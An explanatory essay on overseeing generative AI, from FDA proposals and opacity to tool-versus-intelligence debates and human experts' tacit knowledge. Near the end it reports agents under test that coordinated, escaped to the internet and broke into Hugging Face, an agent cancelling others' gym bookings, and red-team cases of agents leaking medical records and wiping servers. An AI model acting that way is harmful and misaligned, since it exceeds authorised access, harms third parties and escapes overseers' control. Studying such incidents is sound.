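# Generative AI as intelligence or tool, and what this means for trust and oversight

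## The proposal to oversee generative AI as professionals are overseen

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large bodies of data and uses them to produce new text, images or code. The most relevant kind here is the large language model, which developers train first to continue a piece of text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Clinicians already use such programs to interpret laboratory results, choose doses of antibiotics and answer patients' queries, according to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a post from a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. In the United States, software with a medical purpose generally counts as a medical device, as a pacemaker does, and is regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

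David Blumenthal, of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and Bakul Patel, of Google, think overseers should treat clinical generative AI "as a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device" (quoted in Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). They made the case in 2024 in *NEJM AI* and *Harvard Business Review*, and again in 2026 in *JAMA Health Forum*. They would model oversight on the way societies make sure that human clinicians are competent. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, summarised the 2024 version as a call for something like degree programmes, licensing examinations and continuing education. In the 2026 version, the software would take certification examinations, work under expert clinicians as newly qualified doctors do, and later undergo retraining and recertification.

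Patel is Google's senior director of global digital health strategy and regulatory. Google builds generative models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them. That is a reason to read Patel and Blumenthal's argument with care, though it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a post by the consultancy Innolitics, lists other works that the FDA has cited for the same idea, including a licensure framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in *JAMA*.

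### Why the device category fits badly

Device review works best on software with one narrow job. An opinion piece in The Fulcrum gives the example of programs trained on thousands of mammograms to tell early breast cancer from benign conditions. A developer can test such a program by running it on scans with known diagnoses and counting the cancers it missed and the healthy patients it flagged. A language model accepts any question, and Patel and Blumenthal argue that nobody could evaluate every possible interaction before approval. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient give 2^20 combinations, just over a million, without counting different wordings of the question or follow-up questions.

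Stated that way, though, the argument would also apply to a mammogram program, which nobody tests on every possible scan. There are far more than a million possible scans, so testers rely on a sample, which is good enough if it resembles the cases to come. With a general-purpose language model, nobody can say in advance what those cases will be. One user wants a drug interaction checked, another pastes in a scan report and asks whether to worry, and the developer may have planned for neither. The FDA now has a similar concern. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's view that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", even with a representative sample.

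*FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) compares generative AI with clinicians, noting that no medical school tests a student on every situation she will meet in her career. Examiners can rely on a sample because long experience has shown that people who can handle one case of pneumonia can usually handle the next. Whether the same is true of language models is an empirical question that the comparison can't answer.

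Patel and Blumenthal's other reason is that an assessment before release cannot capture everything the software will do afterwards. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* notes that a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. The editorial *Generative AI and large language models in medicine* argues that software that changes an important recommendation when nothing about the patient has changed poses a problem that a deterministic device does not, even if its average performance is good. The software may also be updated after the assessment. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists changes to the underlying model, the developer's instructions to it, its guardrails and its user interface. Any of these changes can leave a hospital with a product that differs from the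 one that was tested.

Some supporters overstate how much generative AI changes through use. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, told Craven that it "evolves over time" and produces new information "the more it is used". Doctors learn from each patient, but a language model in ordinary use generally does not, because its internal numbers stay fixed until a developer changes them or swaps in a new model. There is still a case for repeated checks, but it rests mostly on what developers and users do to the software after release, and much less on any resemblance to a clinician who gains experience.

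Penn LDI also raises the problem of who is responsible. One company may build the underlying model, another may adapt it and a third may extend it with plug-ins, whereas the FDA's software rules work best for a narrow tool from a single manufacturer. This is a good objection to the present rules, but it does not obviously favour the clinician model, since a doctor is one person and not the combined product of several companies.

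Patel and Blumenthal want to carry over the standard of performance that clinicians meet on the way to independent practice, but they say physician certification is not a "literal blueprint". They also call the plan "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism". That distinction is hard to maintain, because they suggest it could be run by either the FDA itself or a public-private national board with authority to certify and decertify clinical AI. They leave open who would pay, and they accept that the scheme needs much more research first.

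### How developers make a language model

The discussion so far has not covered whether anyone understands how the software reaches its answers. Knowing how a language model is made helps explain why this is a problem.

Developers begin with an enormous collection of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They also set up a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. At the start the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training then repeats one exercise. The network receives a stretch of text, tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares this with the token xₜ that did come next and calculates a penalty:

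loss = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The penalty is about 0.7 (using natural logarithms) if the network gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of only 0.01. The program uses calculus to find whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the penalty, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For a large model, this process covers trillions of tokens.

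A network can predict text about antibiotics more easily if it has picked up some regularities of the subject, so training pushes the weights towards values that capture them, without anyone writing in a rule about antibiotics. Developers then train the network further by showing it sample answers, or having people rate its attempts, and adjusting the weights to make preferred answers more probable. When someone asks the finished model a question, it computes probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the software usually draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, the same question can get different answers.

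The makers can inspect every number in this process. Why doesn't that tell them what they want to know? Compare a very small program that a bank might use to score loan applications:

score = income in tens of thousands − 2 × missed payments

The bank lends if the score is zero or more. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and two missed payments scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the bank refuses. With one missed payment, the score would be 3 − 2 = 1, and the bank would lend. Anyone who reads the formula knows what the 2 is for, because a person set it as the deduction for each missed payment.

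GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. They are hard to interpret partly because there are so many, but mainly because a single weight typically plays some part in processing text on many different subjects, and whatever the model has learned about one subject, such as missed payments, is spread over a great many weights. Engineers can rerun every multiplication behind an answer and still be unable to say why the model recommended one drug over another.

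### What makes a system opaque

Opacity means that people cannot tell why a system or a person reached a given result. It has several causes, and Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) is the usual starting point for distinguishing them. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), an essay by the Oxford law professor Cofone, draws similar distinctions and shows why they matter.

Sometimes an organisation keeps the workings secret until someone with authority ends the secrecy. Cofone's example is nH Predict, a program that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after an illness or operation. Nothing in Cofone's account suggests that it is generative AI. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose, but in March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to produce internal documents. The order did not require the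 company to publish the source code.

A company that builds a medical product on another firm's generative AI model may know little about that model's training data or design. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes a voluntary remedy the FDA has suggested, in which model developers would file information with the agency and device makers could refer to it with the developers' permission.

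In other cases the information is available, but the reader lacks the skill to use it. A borrower who is refused a loan, or her lawyer, may not understand a statistical model that any statistician would find routine, and would need an expert to interpret it.

Complexity is harder to separate from opacity, and people often confuse the two. A national tax authority's software can be complex without being opaque in the sense at issue. It may contain millions of lines of code, so that no one person understands all of it, yet a programmer can trace any single tax bill back through steps that people wrote and named for a purpose. Burrell argues that machine learning arranges its calculations to suit the mathematics, regardless of how people reason. In her example of a network that recognises handwritten digits, the network need not divide the task into loops and strokes at all, even though a person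 explaining how to spot an 8 would mention two loops.

This last kind of opacity, which remains even after full disclosure to a skilled reader, invites comparison with human experts. A surgeon who cannot say how she knew that something was wrong is not hiding anything, and a better-educated patient would not learn more from her.

Cofone concedes that engineers often cannot say exactly why a particular input led to a particular output, but adds that they can still describe the data, the error rates and the tests. The nH Predict litigation shows why such information is useful. According to the lawsuit, patients who appealed a refusal won about nine times in ten, and fewer than one in five hundred appealed. Cofone takes this as evidence of large-scale errors. The figures don't quite establish that, since the patients who appealed probably had the strongest cases, and the share of wrong refusals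 among everyone else is unknown. But with these figures, a regulator would have known where to look without understanding the mathematics of the model.

### Three answers to one refused loan

"Explanation" is as ambiguous a word as "opacity". Suppose a bank replaces its simple formula with a language model that reads whole applications. The model turns down the same applicant, who earns 30,000 and has missed two payments, and she asks why.

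A mechanistic explanation would identify the internal steps that caused the refusal, well enough to predict what changing a step would do. An engineer might find a pattern of activity in the network that responds to missed payments, predict that suppressing it will turn the refusal into an approval, and then test the prediction. Reading the little formula was enough to get such an explanation, but getting one for the language model is a research project.

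A reason-giving explanation cites considerations that support the decision. For example, the bank might write that people who have missed two payments are more likely to default. That can be a good reason for refusing the loan even if the model based its output on something else, such as the applicant's postcode.

An after-the-fact explanation is one that somebody constructs after the decision has been made. The bank's analyst could resubmit the application with one missed payment, then with a different postcode, and record which change reverses the result. Or the analyst could ask the model why it refused. The model would generate its answer one token at a time, as it generates any other text, and the answer would very likely give reasons. The categories therefore overlap, because an after-the-fact explanation may consist of reasons or report an experiment.

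The applicant would most like to know whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the refusal. If the postcode caused the refusal, the letter about missed payments is unfaithful, however fluent and sensible it sounds. The same doubt can arise about a human loan officer, who would write much the same letter and whose brain nobody at the bank can inspect. It takes experiments to find out how often people's stated reasons match the real causes of their decisions, and how often a model's do.

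### The argument in five steps

With these terms in hand, the case for overseeing generative AI as societies oversee professionals can be set out as follows.

1. Generative AI is more like an expert than like a device.
2. Both generative AI and human experts are opaque.
3. People rightly trust experts without a mechanistic understanding of how experts think.
4. Like cases deserve like treatment.
5. So regulators should ask for track records before they ask for mechanisms.

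A track record here means measured results on past cases, from tests, trials or use, offered as evidence about future cases. The word "before" in the conclusion indicates priority, so regulators can also ask about mechanisms.

The argument combines ideas from several sources. Step 1 comes from Patel and Blumenthal, whose proposed examinations and supervised practice are ways of building a track record. The two reasons Craven reports from them are about breadth of use and change after release, and neither depends on opacity. Opacity appears in the FDA's summary of two recent studies, quoted by Eglovitch, as one reason device review fails: generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules. Steps 2 to 4 form what can be called the parity argument, which holds that opacity does not count especially against AI because human experts are opaque too.

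Whether the parity argument works depends a good deal on what "opaque" means in step 2. If it means that nobody fully understands the mechanisms involved, the premise is easy to grant for both people and large language models. If it means that neither can give faithful explanations, the premise is a substantial claim about psychology and software, and it might be true of people but not of models, or vice versa. The argument fails if it establishes the premise in the first sense but relies on it in the second.

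Step 3 raises the question of why people trust experts. A patient may trust a surgeon because of her results, but also because she can lose her licence or because she cares whether he lives. If she had no licence to lose and did not care, it is less clear that her results would justify his trust. Few would dispute Step 4 as a principle, but it applies only once someone has shown that the cases are alike in the respects that matter.

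Step 1 gets most of the attention, but the rest of the argument may not depend on it. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades on the strength of trials, while scientists disagreed about how it works. If results can justify using a drug whose mechanism is unsettled, perhaps they can also justify using software whose workings are unsettled, whether it is called an intelligence or a tool.

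The FDA's approach also shows that a regulator can draw on how professionals are examined without treating generative AI as a kind of colleague. In August 2026 the agency issued a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Its announcement describes an approach to testing before release "inspired at a high level by how physicians are trained and evaluated". But Innolitics quotes the FDA's position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", and Covington reads the paper as a sign that the agency does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. The paper is limited evidence of what the FDA will do, since the agency states that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, and RAPS's *GenAI* (2026) reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice.

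Step 1 would still make a practical difference. A device maker seeks permission for a stated intended use, while a doctor's licence covers a whole field of practice and leaves her to judge which cases fall within her competence. Treating a language model as an expert would move it towards the doctor's much broader kind of permission. It could also strengthen the demand for mechanisms, because a sufficiently capable examinee, unlike a drug such as lithium, can learn what examiners reward. An examiner who suspects this has reason to want more evidence than the marks.

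## What it means to call generative AI a tool or an intelligence

Software could be both a tool and an intelligence, because "tool" describes its relation to the people who use it, while "intelligence" describes what it can do. Blumenthal and Patel, however, contrast a "novel form of intelligence" with a device, as though software had to be one or the other. Both words are also imprecise. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, notes that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called intelligence a "suitcase word" because people use it to cover reasoning, perception, learning, planning and self-awareness together.

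### Five marks of a tool

A hammer is a clear example of a tool. Somebody made it for a purpose, and its user controls what it does. It has no goals of its own, and it cannot be held responsible for damage, so if it breaks a window, people blame whoever was using it.

A hammer has all five of these marks, but a thing can have some without the others. A stone that a hiker picks up to drive in a tent peg has a user but no maker. The owner of a burglar alarm decides when to switch it on but doesn't control what sets it off. Somebody who calls generative AI "just a tool" may have any of the five marks in mind, and evidence against one of them doesn't rule out the others.

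### Three definitions of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would cover people, animals and machines alike. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they equate intelligence with success at achieving goals across a wide range of environments, and they turn the idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program, and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of poker. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that could simulate the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones.

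Suppose there were only two environments, one with a 3-bit program and one with a 10-bit program. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that scores 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complicated one gets a total of about 0.100. An agent that scores 0.4 and 0.9 gets about 0.051, so it counts as half as intelligent even though it copes far better with the complicated environment. (In the full sum, complicated environments matter more than this suggests, because there are so many of them.)

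Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Occam's razor does seem out of place in a hospital, where the complicated cases are often the ones that matter. Legg and Hutter also hoped people could turn their definition into a working test, but no general method exists for calculating K, so testers can only approximate the measure.

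The AI researcher François Chollet thinks high test scores can be misleading, because a developer can achieve them with enough training data. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, after allowing for what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn a new card game to the same standard, one after 20 hands and the other after two million, they have equal skill at the game, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

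The ARC-AGI benchmarks are based on Chollet's definition and consist of puzzles that are easy for people but hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Scores can also depend on what the testers allow, such as more computing per puzzle or extra software that helps the model keep notes. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

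The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to treat something as having beliefs and goals, an approach he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program could try to predict its next move by tracing the electronics or reading the code, but it is much easier to assume that the program "wants" to win and "knows" the rules, and then look for the best move. People can also say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, but this does not help anyone who knows how a thermostat works. With a language model, the intentional stance may help a good deal, because nobody can predict the model's behaviour by reading its weights.

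None of these definitions requires experience or feeling, and *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) treats consciousness and intelligence as separate notions whose connection needs an argument. Agency, personhood and responsibility are also distinct from intelligence. Agency is the capacity to start and steer action towards goals. Personhood is a moral or legal status, and the law has granted legal personhood to companies and, in New Zealand, to rivers. Responsibility means that others can fairly blame someone for what she did. A four-year-old is intelligent, conscious, an agent and a person, but nobody would hold her to a contract she had signed.

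### Six cases

The table shows how the marks of a tool apply to some things that people use or hire. The software agent in the last row is a language model with a program around it. The model produces text that includes a command, such as opening a file. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This cycle can repeat for hours without anyone watching.

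| | Made for a purpose? | In use by someone? | Does the user settle what it does? | Goals of its own? | Can it answer for errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | The position, but not the move | Only the one its makers set | No |
| Guide dog | Breeders and trainers had one | Yes | Mostly, but it may refuse a dangerous command | Yes | No |
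| Firm of consultants | A broad one | Yes, by clients | The question, but not the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot | Many at once | Yes | The question, but not the answer | In dispute | No |
| Software agent | Many at once | Mainly at the start | The task, but not the steps | In dispute | No |

A calculator has every mark of a tool and meets none of the definitions of intelligence, since it can do only arithmetic and learns nothing. A chess engine is harder to classify. It is like a tool in that it has users and cannot answer for anything, but the intentional stance works very well on it. Because it has no skill outside chess, though, it would score very low on Legg and Hutter's sum.

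The guide dog can do a wider range of things than the engine, such as finding a kerb, avoiding a cyclist and learning a new route. Its owner depends on this intelligence, especially on the dog's readiness to disobey when she tells it to step into traffic. So a user can rely on something *because* she does not decide everything it does. The firm of consultants has intelligence and goals of its own, and a client can still use it for his own ends. The main difference from the dog is that he can demand an explanation from the firm or sue it.

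The terms "tool" and "intelligence" therefore overlap considerably. They differ when a system chooses its own means, and differ more when it has its own goals. A chatbot that answers one question and stops raises few difficulties in either respect. The software agent raises more, because its user may learn what it did only afterward.

### Whether good answers are enough

Early in 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in a comment in *Nature* that human-level artificial intelligence already exists. They consider a system generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They don't require it to be perfect, since no person knows everything, or to work as a brain does.

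Erika Johnson, writing for the four scholars' university, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest requires adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues argue that the best language models have reached the first two levels.

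Some of this evidence depends on the test setup. Johnson mentions a March 2025 test in which judges held text conversations with a person and a machine. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the experimenters had told it to play a particular kind of person, but only about 36% of the time without that instruction. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference is some evidence of its ability to follow instructions, but it makes the 73% a poor measure of its intelligence.

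Chen and colleagues' broader case rests on fairness. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports their argument. They point out that people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and they ask that machines be judged the same way. This resembles the parity argument, but it concerns intelligence rather than trust.

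Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who replied under the post, objects that good answers could come from something with no intelligence at all. His example is a table that lists every possible message with a sensible reply. A program that only looked up replies in the table would converse perfectly, and the only intelligence involved would belong to the people who wrote the table. Maudlin grants that such a table would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible messages of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the example is only meant to show that behaviour does not guarantee intelligence.

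It does show that, but Chen and colleagues treat behaviour as evidence that accumulates, and evidence can be strong without being a guarantee. No real program can store an answer to everything, so one that handles many new questions well must be using regularities of some kind. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers and be much smaller than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

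Maudlin's other argument is better. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but not if she knows that skilled people have filled the shop with imitations. Similarly, it matters that a language model was trained on a vast amount of human writing. A student who solves a difficult problem without her phone most likely worked it out, but when a model solves it, the solution may have been in the training data. Testers therefore have a reason to use fresh problems, and to require more of them from a model than from a student, but not to ignore the results.

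Other replies concern the definition. Daniel Story, another commenter, notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans, even though moving about is part of what humans can do. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence. It argues that such intelligence is a mix of abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. That seems right, and someone who wants to know whether a model can read an X-ray can still ask about that ability directly.

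The commenter Will Conner challenges Chen and colleagues on agency, finding it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations. They concede that language models don't do this unprompted, but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave accurate answers only when asked. Conner thinks this needs far more argument than they give it. Even if they are right, an oracle that speaks only when asked has users and no goals of its own, so it keeps some of the main marks of a tool. Their conclusion would not by itself show that generative AI is anything like a professional.

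### Human intelligence at second hand

Other writers grant that language models are useful but attribute the intelligence to the people whose writing the models were trained on. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two of its departments, says that AI is a product of human intelligence and should not be seen as an artificial form of it. *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*, from the US bishops' conference, quotes the note: "Like any tool, AI is an extension of human power". In *AI*, a commentary in the Vatican's newspaper, Andrea Tornielli (2025) writes more bluntly that AI performs tasks but does not think.

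Being a product of human intelligence does not, on its own, prevent something from being intelligent, since that describes only its origin. The note's further reason is that it uses "intelligence" for something much richer than success at tasks. This notion starts from the belief that God created humans in his image, and it includes the will, the emotions, the body and relationships with others. Someone without that faith can still see the use of the richer notion. For example, a patient may need only the ability to do the task from whatever interprets her blood test, but she may want a doctor who knows what it is to be afraid when she is deciding whether to stop treatment.

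*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on theology. It compares language models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what others know. A market price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one figure, which buyers can act on without knowing those facts. A language model condenses large amounts of text in a comparable way. Farrell and colleagues say that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing at a distance with thousands of earlier applicants.

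Farrell and colleagues describe intelligent agents as perceiving a changing world, building models of it, revising those models in the light of evidence and coming up with new goals. They see no reason why a machine could never do this, but they hold that language models don't, and that making them larger won't help. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), two of them, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, again called it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

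The comparison with libraries explains a lot about chatbots, including why their answers tend to be most accurate on subjects that many people have written about. It is less convincing as an argument against intelligence. A doctor also got most of her knowledge from textbooks and teachers, and nobody concludes that her patients are really dealing with the textbooks. Her ability to check what she has read against the patient in front of her and change her mind would set her apart. A chatbot that only produces text has little opportunity to do that, but an agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries another command does at least part of it.

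Even on this comparison, generative AI is not a tool in the way a hammer is. No single trader determines what a market does, and markets can crash without anyone intending it. Farrell and colleagues note that societies responded to earlier technologies of this kind with new institutions, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. Their view therefore still leaves regulators with substantial work.

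### Software that acts

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks "tool" is the wrong word for AI. In a talk at Davos in January 2026, which appears in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that a person with a knife decides whether to cut salad or commit murder, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself". He added that AI can learn and change by itself, and that AI agents have shown they can acquire a will to survive. He did not claim that they are conscious, and said there is no evidence at all that they feel anything.

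Events later in 2026 bear some of this out. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's bookings. The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in separate closed environments. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work and reached the open internet, and many of them moved on to Hugging Face to look for information that would help with the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) stresses that nobody had specifically authorised such actions.

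The set-up matters here too, because the testers had asked for hacking and some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI called the agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluations. If that is correct, the agents took their goal from the testers and found their own means. Harari's knife would then still be making the user's salad, but cutting things the user hadn't pointed it at. The break-ins are good evidence against the idea that users decide what an agent does, but much weaker evidence that agents have goals of their own, let alone a will to survive.

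Harari's claim about learning holds in a limited sense. An agent with fixed weights can still save notes and consult them later, which may be enough to change its behavior from one week to the next.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, want to keep the word "tool". In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a new species. They find "intelligence" too vague to be useful and prefer to discuss capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They think AI will keep becoming more capable, but that people can decide how much power to give it. They recommend controls that engineers already know, such as giving software only the permissions a job requires, monitoring it, and making its actions reversible.

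They also make predictions that could prove them wrong. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Election results will test the first claim, but the second is harder to test. They discount experiments in which people give small sums to charity, because people often donate willingly. By that standard, even a chatbot that outperformed every professional fundraiser would not refute them, and few ethics committees would approve an experiment that asked people for a serious sacrifice.

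The July attack is more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July. They could answer, perhaps rightly, that the tighter permissions and better monitoring they recommend might have prevented it. But their essay also relies on market forces to drive companies towards such controls, and a leading company with strong commercial reasons to contain its agents failed to do so. The claim that "We can remain in control" leaves open whether companies will do what control requires.

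### From the label to a rule

Many people assume that the label we give AI determines which rules it needs. According to a course page at Aalborg University, for example, Denmark can rely more on adapting its existing rules if AI is "normal", but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional.

Writers who call AI a tool can still favor very different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a tool and oppose drastic measures against it. The Irish Times column *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* also calls it a tool, one that cannot be accountable for anything, but argues that the United States and China should agree on something like a disarmament treaty. Writers who disagree about the label can also reach similar conclusions about policy. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their label but says their policy conclusions may well be right,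 for reasons that have more to do with AI being abnormal.

Regulators demand a great deal of evidence about pacemakers, which are tools, but nobody wants to license chess engines, even though they are intelligent enough to beat any human player. In both cases, regulators are responding to what could go wrong and who could stop it.

A system's particular properties are a better guide to trust and oversight than whether it is called a tool or an intelligence. If a system is general, a test on one kind of case may not cover the others, whether or not it is intelligent. If it is autonomous, it needs limits on what it may do before a person checks it. K. Ramarao Kanneganti, a technologist interviewed in The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, distinguishes between giving an agent information and giving it authority. For example, an email that an agent drafts can't embarrass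 anyone until a person sends it.

Unpredictability is a reason to look for failures that nobody has thought of. In *AI does not know what it doesn’t know*, Nageswaran describes an experiment in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had real email accounts and lasting memory. They documented 11 successes, including cases where agents disclosed private medical records and wiped email servers. The researchers did not work from a list of known weaknesses, and several failures came from interactions that no single design decision had caused. A developer who tested only for expected faults would probably have missed them.

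These properties also matter more in combination. A pacemaker acts for years without anyone approving each pulse, but it does one job, so engineers can study in advance most of the ways it might fail. A chatbot takes on almost any subject, but a person can read its answer before acting on it. A software agent with broad permissions has neither protection. A rule for "AI tools" or "artificial intelligences" would treat the chatbot and the agent alike, but the agent needs a tighter rule, even when both run on the same model.

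Labels still matter, however. A legislature can't list every relevant property each time it writes a law, so it uses categories such as "medical device", which work as long as the properties they stand for occur together. Labels also affect what people worry about. Sinha argues that the word "hallucination" suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth and has briefly stopped doing so, whereas a model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. An official who thinks of errors as lapses may wait for them to pass. The word "tool" can also mislead if it suggests that the person who typed the request chose everything the system did in response.

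Blumenthal and Patel's scheme does not need the label. Guide dog schools assess their dogs, train each one with its future owner and check on the pair afterwards, all without treating the dogs as professionals. The schools do this because a dog will have to make its own choices on streets where no trainer has walked with it. Generative AI that faces similarly open-ended work could justify similar checks. Whether it would pass them is a separate question, as is whether passing should bring a doctor's other privileges.

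The Vatican's note is certain about what AI is, but it still calls for people to judge individual applications in context. That is sensible, partly because context can change whether a model is better described as a tool or an intelligence. If a hospital lets a model draft prescriptions but requires a doctor to sign them, the model is more of a tool than it would be if it could send them to the pharmacy by itself.

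## How far human experts can explain their judgements

The parity argument depends on human experts being opaque, and some doctors say that they are. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, write that even a decision to admit someone to intensive care is often partly inexplicable, because it involves intuition or implicit bias. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 British clinicians who read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Some of them described clinical decision-making as a black box, and one mentioned having "a bit of instinct and gut to rely on". These are doctors' impressions of their own minds, though, and psychologists have found reasons to treat such impressions with caution.

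### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, coined the term tacit knowledge for what people know but can't put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he pointed out that most people can pick out a friend's face in a large crowd but can't say how they do it. He had earlier used the example of cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. For a given lean, the sharpness of the curve she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed, so at half the speed she has to turn four times as sharply. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it from a book wouldn't teach someone to ride.

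In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described five stages in acquiring a skill: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver changes gear at the speed her instructor told her to. As an advanced beginner she also listens to the engine, and once she is competent she can decide what to attend to. A proficient driver senses immediately that she is taking a wet bend too fast, but she still has to decide whether to brake. An expert lifts her foot from the accelerator without having to decide. The brothers thought that an expert pressed for her rules can only repeat the ones she learnt as a novice, which she no longer uses. They believed this was why programmers who interviewed experts and turned the answers into software got poor results.

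Experts may be able to explain more of what they know than the Dreyfus account suggests. *Critical Decision Method* (1993), by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter, describes nurses caring for premature babies who could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses had little to say when asked in general how they knew. The researchers then asked about particular babies they remembered, one incident at a time, and the nurses could describe in detail how each baby had looked. Their descriptions produced a list of signs, including some that had not appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

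### Wrong accounts of causes

The nurses at least realised they couldn't explain their judgements. A fluent but wrong explanation is worse, because nobody then has a reason to look further.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, found that ordinary people can misidentify the reasons for their own judgements. In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop were asked to choose the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

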